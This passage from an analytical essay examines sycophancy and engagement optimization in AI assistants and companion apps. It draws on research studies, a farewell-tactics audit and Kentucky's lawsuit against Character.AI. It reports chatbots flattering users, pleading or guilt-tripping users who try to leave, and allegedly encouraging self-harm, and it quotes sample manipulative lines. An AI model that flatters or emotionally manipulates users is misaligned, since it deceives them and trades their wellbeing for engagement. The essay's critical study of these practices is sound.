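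The Times also reported that the restored version, called GG, was sycophantic. Altman admitted at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have undone improvements in math, science and coding.

### What sycophancy does to people

Everyday sycophancy is harder to notice than the April replies, which were easy to mock. The technology news site The Decoder describes a case from a study of 11 models. Someone asked whether it was wrong to leave trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o answered "No", called the person's intention to clean up commendable, and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

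*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

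Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which participants received either sycophantic or critical replies about a conflict. The changes in the table are the effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | What they did | Change in feeling they were right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined a conflict and read a warm or machine-like reply | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
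| 801 | Imagined a conflict and read a reply labeled as human or AI | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Willingness to repair covered apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behavior. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, the most realistic of the three tasks. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the first and third experiments rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

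The live chat experiment doesn't show how much flattery alone affects people, because it compared praise with condemnation. The researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people who apologized more readily because an AI had scolded them.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) provides a better comparison. Its five studies had 3,075 participants and compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. The paper reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

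In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two assistants. Those who got the sycophantic one felt they received more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but no more useful information. Another 592 people had a similar conversation, then imagined raising the problem with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

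The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. People who used the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but spent no less time with other people. Still, a small effect matters more when hundreds of millions of people use an assistant, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect grows or fades.

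In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them less able to take that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral assistant did. This suggests that condemnation accounts for some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

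None of these experiments studied people in crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to a hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have had a crisis anyway. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. A developer that looked only at engagement would count those conversations as successes.

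### Whether users prefer it

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

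In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test. When simulated users kept pressing it toward wrong answers, its accuracy on factual questions was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy first and stay respectful raised accuracy to 81.9%, while instructions to be strongly sycophantic lowered it to 8.7%.

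The researchers then assigned about 400 people to one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one. Half discussed policy questions, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and less trustworthy than the model without special instructions. The strongly sycophantic version scored no higher than that ordinary model on any of these ratings. So adding to the model's default flattery didn't raise approval, but removing some of it lowered it. The accurate version didn't lead to better emails either, so participants got little benefit to make up for a less pleasant conversation.

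### Whether encouragement is part of good help

Defenders of a friendly assistant can point out that good teachers and doctors encourage people too. Someone who is ashamed of a first draft may never write a second if she hears only what's wrong with it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on a ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support. They conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

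In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, warm wording did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The effect came from what the reply endorsed. A developer can therefore remove the false endorsement without making replies less warm. In the case of the trash in the park, praising the person's wish to clean up was fine, but answering "No" was a mistake.

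Warmth and endorsement are harder to separate in training. The Meta experiment with automatic judges showed that criteria such as empathy can produce inappropriate agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warm made some of them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer that wants a kind assistant has to check whether it also agrees with users when it shouldn't.

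We can't tell from the forum posts whether the comfort made users' lives better or only helped for an evening. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, but they didn't feel better understood by other people than the neutral group did, and their general mood was no better. Many forum users found the praise irritating, and some suspected that the offers at the end of each answer were meant to keep them talking.

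The defense therefore holds only for tone and feelings. An assistant can tell a man who is furious with his brother that anyone would be hurt by what happened, but it shouldn't tell him he was right to empty their joint account.

### Training error or corruption

If raters can't recognize a false answer, or a judge's criteria reward too much empathy, the resulting sycophancy is a training error rather than corruption. But developers are to blame for such an error once the risk is well known. By April 2025, researchers had been discussing sycophancy for about four years, and Anthropic had had a test for it since 2022. OpenAI had itself published rules against its models flattering users. Even if the training mistake was honest, OpenAI was careless not to test for sycophancy before the launch.

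The heart-emoji experiment is closer to corruption. Han and colleagues saw helpfulness fall as they put more weight on hearts, and they judged the version with the smaller weight to be a healthy balance. They had chosen hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would stay, and they warned that the signal mainly captured positive tone. Hearts are therefore weak evidence of any other benefit to the user that might justify a small loss of helpfulness. Using that version in a product would mean knowingly giving people slightly worse help in exchange for their approval.

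How to judge the GPT-4o launch depends on which account is right. If the testers could only say that the model felt off, the people in charge may have sincerely believed the A/B results were better evidence of what helped users. That would be a bad mistake in weighing the evidence, and OpenAI has admitted as much.

The Times account makes this reading harder to accept. According to its sources, specialists had warned that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and too free with validation, traits that could bring people back without helping them. After such a warning, a rise in daily return visits no longer shows that a model is useful. A company guided by its users' good would have delayed the release long enough to find out whether the model helped them, and the delay would have done the company little harm. If the reporting is accurate, the company put approval and return visits ahead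 of the assistant's purpose, whatever the people involved believed about their motives.

OpenAI's later conduct is mixed. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI's willingness to accept those complaints is some evidence that it cared about more than approval. By October, it was also pursuing more daily users and letting people choose a friendlier personality, which is harmless if it changes only the tone.

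Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the place to look for corruption now is a developer's decision to keep the default. Extra flattery won no more approval than the default, so a developer has little reason to add any. It has more reason to leave the default alone, because a few sentences of instructions made GPT-5.4-mini much harder to talk out of a correct answer, and people liked it less. A developer that knows this and keeps the more agreeable version to protect its satisfaction scores is letting approval govern its assistant, even if it never trained the model to flatter anyone.

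## How companion apps keep users from leaving

Flattering answers can hold the attention of users who had no plan to leave. Companion apps, whose AI characters act as friends, partners or confidants, can also respond when users say they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied these responses in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper.

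The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, since anyone can close the app without doing so. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. So the most involved users are also the most likely to tell the app that they are leaving.

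### The audit of 1,200 farewells

The team then tested six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character and then sending a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The goodbyes therefore came from a simulated user, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Two authors read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

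| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
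| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had said nothing about leaving | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Pleading or pressure appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

Versions of the paper give different overall figures for manipulative replies. The counts for each app add up to 374, which is 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used the tactics, or 31.2% of the replies to all 1,200 farewells. An earlier version gave 43%, and the phrase "nearly half" is still in the later version's discussion. The older figure may have come from leaving out Chai as well as Flourish, which would give 43.4%.

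These figures don't show why the characters plead. Developers might have instructed them to or trained them for longer conversations, or the characters might have picked up the habit from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Chai's researchers had openly trained chatbots to prolong conversations two years earlier, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas's team picked popular characters at random, and some may plead because they were designed as jealous boyfriends or vampires. That explanation is less convincing for Replika, which offers each user a single companion under the slogan "The AI companion who cares".

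Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and at the time it had no ads or premium add-ons. Its clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave. This comparison can't establish that financial incentives explain the other five apps' behavior, because Flourish also differs from most of them in its purpose, its users and the kind of character it offers.

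### What the pleas do to people

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell chosen from a short list. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or with one of five tactics (the team didn't test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then keep talking for up to ten minutes or use an on-screen button to end the conversation at any time. They didn't know they would be paid extra for staying.

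In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary company's app. They rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and how liable the company should be.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
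| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The much-quoted figure of 14 times more engagement comes from the second row, where the average number of messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60. The figure is so large because almost nobody wrote again after an ordinary goodbye. The same tactic kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer.

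Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat, and the team used these ratings to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it when Jessie had "one more thing" to say. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not for the extra time, probably because people were sending brief complaints. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. These estimates are less certain than the main result because the team assigned the replies at random but relied on participants to report their feelings.

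Researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a chatbot's manipulative reply to their goodbye. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in about 43% the person answered politely. One participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot, Jessie, described grabbing their arm, while another asked, "Are you threatening me?"

Participants said goodbye because they were told to and had no pressing reason to leave, so staying another minute out of curiosity was little trouble. The effect might be smaller on someone who badly wants to sleep, or larger on someone who has confided in the same character for a year. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, but nobody has tested it after months.

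The two right-hand columns matter most for whether the market will correct the practice. People wanted to quit after coercive or needy messages and were more inclined to hold the company liable. The curiosity hook, which kept people longest, did not raise either rating by a statistically significant amount. A company that dropped whatever users complained about would therefore lose the clingy characters and keep the most effective tactic. However, curiosity holds people less when they think the message is meant to manipulate them, according to a later abstract of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

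### Dark patterns that work through a relationship

Researchers on dark patterns have mostly studied screens and menus. An online shop may label the button for refusing a discount "No, I like paying full price", or a service may let people delete their accounts only from a desktop computer. These tricks rely on embarrassment, confusion or inconvenience. De Freitas and colleagues classify the farewell tactics as a separate, relational kind of dark pattern because those tactics rely on users' manners and affection.

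A user's relationship with a companion gives the developer more ways to keep them from leaving than a menu does. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that in an earlier study, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* introduces De Freitas's account of these bonds, in which users both become attached to a companion and take care of it. A message like "Please don't leave, I need you!" appeals to the user as a caregiver.

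Unlike most dark patterns, this kind may still work after people see through it. Many participants knew that the program's replies were meant to keep them from leaving, said so, and still took care to leave politely. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics meet the US Federal Trade Commission staff's description of dark patterns as designs that obscure, subvert or impair a consumer's autonomy. "Impair" seems the right word for the polite participants, who knew how to leave but had come to feel that doing so was rude.

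### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the maker of Character.AI and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identifies the case as the first a state has brought over chatbot harm. Coleman wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the practices he considers unlawful.

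The main claim about design in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is that the company built its characters to attract children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". According to Kentucky, the characters imitate human feeling so that users bond with them, and the company adds new characters to follow demand and keep people on the site. Kentucky also alleges that the founders knew the risks from their work at Google, which had declined to release a similar system. It quotes Shazeer describing his plan in 2023 to "launch as fast as we can".

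The complaint puts use at more than 2 billion minutes a month among over 20 million monthly users. That average of about 100 minutes each, or three to four minutes a day, isn't alarming, but it can hide a small group who talk for hours every night, and those users would matter most in a case about dependence. Kentucky alleges that the company tracked use by age group. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the state's figures from company records, which show 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. These account totals don't show how many hours the heaviest users spent, or whether the company treated those hours as a success or a warning.

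Kentucky first filed the suit heavily redacted, then filed an unredacted version in October 2026. The Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starving. Another encouraged a user thinking about self-harm. A user had also written to the company's help center that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to jump off a bridge.

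These exchanges are appalling if they happened as Kentucky describes, but they are poor evidence of engagement optimization, because insulting users isn't an obvious way to keep them. They fit better with Kentucky's other charge, that the company released a defective product without proper safeguards. To show that the company put engagement ahead of users' good, the state would need something like a record of staff choosing a version because it increased use, knowing that it made some people worse off.

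Much else is unproven. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, and that the filing alleges some of the people involved were children but doesn't give everyone's age. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) couldn't reproduce the behavior, but the company had changed the product by then. Character.AI didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the new filing. It has said that it puts users' safety first, and in November 2025 it ended open-ended chats for users under 18. State officials say that children can get around this limit with a false birthdate, and that the company or a future owner could lift it at any time.

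Horwitz also reports that in January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled an earlier suit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida. His mother had alleged that a Character.AI chatbot urged him to kill himself. Google says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products. The settlement left the facts undecided. By late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of the court records that also covers the suits against OpenAI.

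There may never be a full trial, because the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. The court approved bidding rules on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Forty attorneys general have asked for child-safety and privacy terms in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They have reason to worry, because a buyer would be paying for what the company calls its "large and engaged user base", in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), and would want to keep those users engaged.

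### What good a companion app serves

The person with the café wanted advice, and we can ask whether that advice was good. It's less clear what a companion app owes its users. Suppose a widower talks to one every evening. One night at eleven he says good night, because his daughter is coming at nine the next morning, and the character answers, "You're leaving already?" Whether that reply corrupts the app's role depends on what the role is for. If the role serves no good, it was bad to begin with, and the reply doesn't corrupt it.

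Character.AI calls itself an AI "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy papers, and even Kentucky accepts that the company designed its product for amusement rather than accuracy. That purpose explains some of the pleas companions make when users try to leave. Thrillers end their chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and a user who chose a possessive vampire may be delighted when it seizes her arm, since she and the developer both know it's a story.

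But entertainment should be judged by whether people enjoy it, and enjoyment explained none of the extra time in the farewell experiments. A cliffhanger is also followed by a next chapter, whereas Jessie had nothing in particular to tell when she said she had "one more thing" to say. So even by the standard most favorable to the companies, the hook kept people without giving them more of what they came for. The widower also isn't using the app as entertainment, and a company that advertises a companion "who cares" has encouraged him to expect something other than entertainment.

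People normally want to spend no more time with an assistant than the task requires, but a widower who talks to a companion app for an hour may have wanted the company itself, as he would with a friend. Long sessions and daily visits are therefore weaker evidence of corruption in a companion than in an assistant, and a developer who counts them isn't necessarily measuring the wrong thing.

An app can supply some of what people value in companionship, such as being listened to and having someone remember what they said last week, even if it doesn't care about anyone. That may not be friendship, if friends must each wish the other well. There is fairly good evidence that companion apps help in the short run. De Freitas and colleagues point to their earlier finding that companions relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one of their experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced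 loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not reduce it. Throughout another, which lasted a week, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely after their sessions.

Companionship also has its own standards. Oakley and Cocking count a person's idea of friendship among the ideals that can regulate conduct. Most people's idea of friendship includes wanting a friend to sleep, work and see other friends. By that ideal, the widower's companion should welcome his daughter's coming visit and might ask him tomorrow how it went.

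The third, more ambitious answer is that the app should relieve loneliness so that people can return to one another. This is the closest of the three to medicine, because success would often mean that the user needs the app less. A developer who took it seriously would be pleased to see the widower use the app less in the evenings if he had joined a choir.

Controlled studies give little sign that AI companionship benefits users. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But the researchers assigned the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked more. A trial that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran the same year gives stronger evidence, because it randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to models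 that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. Over a month, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking models less, yet they grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. Their psychological and social health showed no clear benefit.

Wanting something more while liking it less is a familiar sign of dependence. It also undermines the usual defense of retention, that people come back because they are getting something good. But a month is a short time, and not all the participants were lonely or looking for a companion. An isolated person may stand to gain or lose more than the average participant.

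Defining a companion app's role as sending users back to other people asks too much. If the widower is housebound and his friends are dead, an hour of conversation does him good even if it leads to nothing else. We wouldn't call a novel a failure because it didn't get him out of the house. Companionship is a better definition, provided the app doesn't crowd out the sleep, work and human company that a friend would want for him. This condition is weaker than requiring the app to send him back to people, but the app still violates it when it pleads with him at eleven o'clock not to leave.

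### When a friend says "don't go yet"

Human friends say much the same things. A friend who is enjoying the evening may protest when the widower gets up to leave, and the widower would probably be a little hurt if nobody ever did. If the words are innocent when a friend says them, the problem with the app must be something other than the words.

One difference is that the friend's words are true, since the friend wants him to stay and will miss him. When a character says that it exists solely for him and needs him, there is no good reason to believe that closing the app harms it. Philosophers may one day have to revise that judgment for some AI system, but a developer who believed today that characters suffer whenever a user leaves would be unlikely to create millions of them. The character's line deceives nobody in a vampire story, where readers know it is fiction, but it is a lie when told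 to a man who half believes it.

People's politeness makes it worse when a companion app pleads with them to stay. They soften their goodbyes because an abrupt one can hurt the person being left. The app relies on that consideration even though there is probably nobody to hurt. When a widower stays ten more minutes to spare the character's feelings, the developer gains the extra use.

The developer's gain is also a difference, but a smaller one than it seems, because a friend who gets someone to stay gains his company. Her gain depends on both of them enjoying the evening, and it would shrink if he sat there miserably checking the time. An app that earns money from ads or renewals can profit from ten more minutes of use whether the user enjoys or resents them.

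Friends also respond to a person's reasons for leaving. If he says his daughter is visiting, a good friend lets him go. She has to get up early herself, and she will remember if he looked tired. A companion character never gets tired, and the audited apps sent pleas to stay after only four exchanges, when they had almost no information about the user or why he was leaving. Those pleas can't have been for his sake, because they didn't depend on anything about him.

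A person's plea not to leave can be as bad as a chatbot's. After the first experiment, participants compared Jessie on Reddit to possessive former partners. A person or chatbot that says "I exist solely for you" whenever a friend gets up to leave is a bad friend.

Sometimes a companion app should try to keep a person from leaving. If a user's goodbye suggests that he means to kill himself, the app should keep him talking, ask directly whether he is safe, and help him reach a crisis line or someone nearby, rather than reply "Goodbye and take care." The longer conversation would count as retention in the usage figures, but a friend would do the same. Unlike an attempt to increase engagement, it responds to his danger and ends when he has help.

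### What the California and New York laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it is artificial. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

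New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It requires companion apps to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The apps must also tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (but no more than once a day) and every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

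Neither statute forbids a character to plead with someone who is leaving. An early draft of California's bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. The notices are a weak substitute. Jessie's most effective line held people for 98 seconds on average, so a reminder after three hours would come too late, and the participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. For now, a state that wants to challenge the tactics has to argue that they are unfair or deceptive under general consumer law, as Kentucky argues about Character.AI's design.

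## Attention targets and advertising in general-purpose assistants

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can prolong a conversation without pleading with the user to stay. Suppose a man asks it how long to roast a chicken. It gives him a time and a temperature, then asks whether he'd like a recipe for gravy. The question improves his dinner if he had forgotten about gravy, but he may say yes only because the assistant offered, and eat much the same meal. He sends twice as many messages in both cases, so the developer's usage figures are the same whether or not the offer helped him.

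### Closing questions

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, and several complained that chatbots kept prompting them to continue the conversation. One said that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. Another told the chatbot to stop asking questions, and it ended the exchange by replying that it wouldn't bother them any more.

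Complaints like these show that closing questions are common enough to annoy people, but not how much longer they make people stay. In the farewell experiments with companion apps, a promise of "one more thing" kept people chatting, which hints at an effect, but those participants had already said goodbye. A developer could measure the effect by removing closing questions for a random half of its users. If those users finished their tasks just as well with fewer messages, the questions were adding messages without helping people finish their tasks.

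Questions that come before an answer are easier to defend, because the assistant may need the information, such as whether the chicken is stuffed. But they can still have side effects. In an experiment described in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who got no clarifying questions spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing the model's answer. People who got them spent about 23% less time on the review and about 27% less on the evaluation that followed. They may have been right to feel more confident, but some of the answers violated the task's constraints, and people who read more quickly are less likely to notice such errors.

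Since August 2025, OpenAI has had ChatGPT show a reminder suggesting a break during long sessions. This is some evidence against a policy of making conversations as long as possible, but it is weak because the reminder appears only after someone has been chatting for a while. In the example OpenAI published, the two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither mentions stopping.

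### Memory and unprompted messages

Memory is harder to judge because it's so useful. A woman planning a wedding doesn't want to explain the guest list every time she opens the app. But memory also makes it harder for her to switch to a competitor, and it can make the assistant's replies feel like they come from someone who knows her.

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed a man who had spent months building a romantic companion inside ChatGPT. After OpenAI changed the model, he said the company had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform and got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". He knew he was talking to a program, but his history with the persona tied him to one company's product.

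He is one man, and few people use an assistant this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

Attachment is associated with longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes the conversations of people who had become deeply involved with chatbots, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages, even after accounting for how far into the conversation each message came. This doesn't show that the romance prolonged the conversation, because someone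 who is already infatuated will both say so and keep talking. The study also didn't isolate the effect of memory.

There is evidence that people become attached to assistants and that a shared history makes leaving harder, but much less evidence that a developer built memory for that purpose. Internal tests would help show what a developer intended. A team that judged a memory feature by whether it saved people from repeating themselves would have a different goal from one that judged it by how few people cancelled.

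Even less is publicly known about unprompted messages. An assistant that writes first can prompt a visit the user hadn't planned. That is welcome if the message warns her that a prescription is about to run out, but a nuisance if it only asks how she's feeling. OpenAI developed a personal assistant called Pulse, which prepares updates for people without waiting for a question. The company postponed work on it in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. To judge such a feature, one would want to know how often people acted on its messages, not just how often they opened them.

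### Eighteen people who kept coming back

*Engagement-Optimized Care* gives the fullest account of how users experience engagement optimization. Vecchione and colleagues recruited 18 American adults who were already using chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. Over six months, they interviewed all 18, had eight keep a diary for four weeks, held two focus groups with a total of seven participants, and conducted exit interviews with eight.

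Most of the participants had started with emails, assignments or planning rather than seeking emotional support, and drifted into talking about their relationships and worries. One noticed the change only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Many had few alternatives. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate from an online service. A remote worker with little human contact relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend".

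Participants valued the chatbot because it was always available, cost little and didn't judge them. But several called it a yes-man, and many had written standing instructions telling it not to flatter them. Diary entries recorded sessions lasting from fifteen minutes to four hours. One participant felt something like withdrawal after cutting back. Another said that a chatbot's continual questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a later conversation with a human therapist resolved what the chatbot had amplified.

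Vecchione and colleagues conclude that people often keep using these systems because they lack other support, and that continued use shouldn't count as a sign of trust. This weakens the argument that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. Someone may return every evening to a chatbot she thinks encourages her to overthink, because the alternative costs $200. Her return shows that she prefers the chatbot to nothing, and she may well be right, but it doesn't show that she is getting good help.

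The research team acknowledges most of the study's limits. The sample is small, American and self-selected, and people who volunteer for such research may think about their chatbot use more than others do. Keeping a diary may have changed what participants noticed. The team excluded anyone in acute distress, and it began with the view that existing governance of these systems is inadequate.

The participants also could not see why a chatbot behaved as it did, which limits what their accounts can show about engagement optimization. One said that companies "want increased engagement", which was a reasonable inference but not something the participant had observed. Another had learned about the farewell tactics of companion apps and was watching for them. The paper itself largely assumes that developers optimize for engagement. Its participants are good witnesses to the closing questions and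 to their own difficulty in leaving, but evidence about a company's training signals and targets needs to come from people who worked there.

### OpenAI's stated aim and its growth target

When OpenAI introduced its break reminders, it said it was optimizing ChatGPT to help people make progress, learn something or solve a problem, "and then get back to" their lives. The company said it didn't aim to hold their attention, and it played down time spent as a measure while still tracking return visits.

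Time spent and return visits are different quantities. A person who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning adds almost nothing to total time spent but counts as a daily active user all year. The company could therefore pursue more daily users without contradicting the statement.

It did so within about ten weeks. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from four people with access to the company's internal chat. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo that set the target of 5% more daily users. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, that means at least ten million more people.

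OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement", and a target for daily users can be consistent with that. A bank, for example, can gain users without manipulating anyone by making its app crash less. The reason given for OpenAI's target is more worrying than the number. If some people came back less often because GPT-5 flattered them less, their leaving was partly a sign that the fix had worked, and OpenAI should not treat it simply as a loss to be recovered.

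Other explanations are possible. Some people may have found GPT-5 slow, or cold in ways that had nothing to do with honesty. We would most need to know whether anyone at OpenAI tried to separate these groups before setting the goal, but the reporting doesn't show this. Some people at the company understood the danger. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research there, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

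In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to concentrate on ChatGPT's core functions. He postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, according to PPC Land. The delay in advertising suggests that OpenAI cared about more than immediate income. It doesn't show whether the company wanted to serve users better or compete for daily users, since improving the core product could do both.

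### How ads in ChatGPT work

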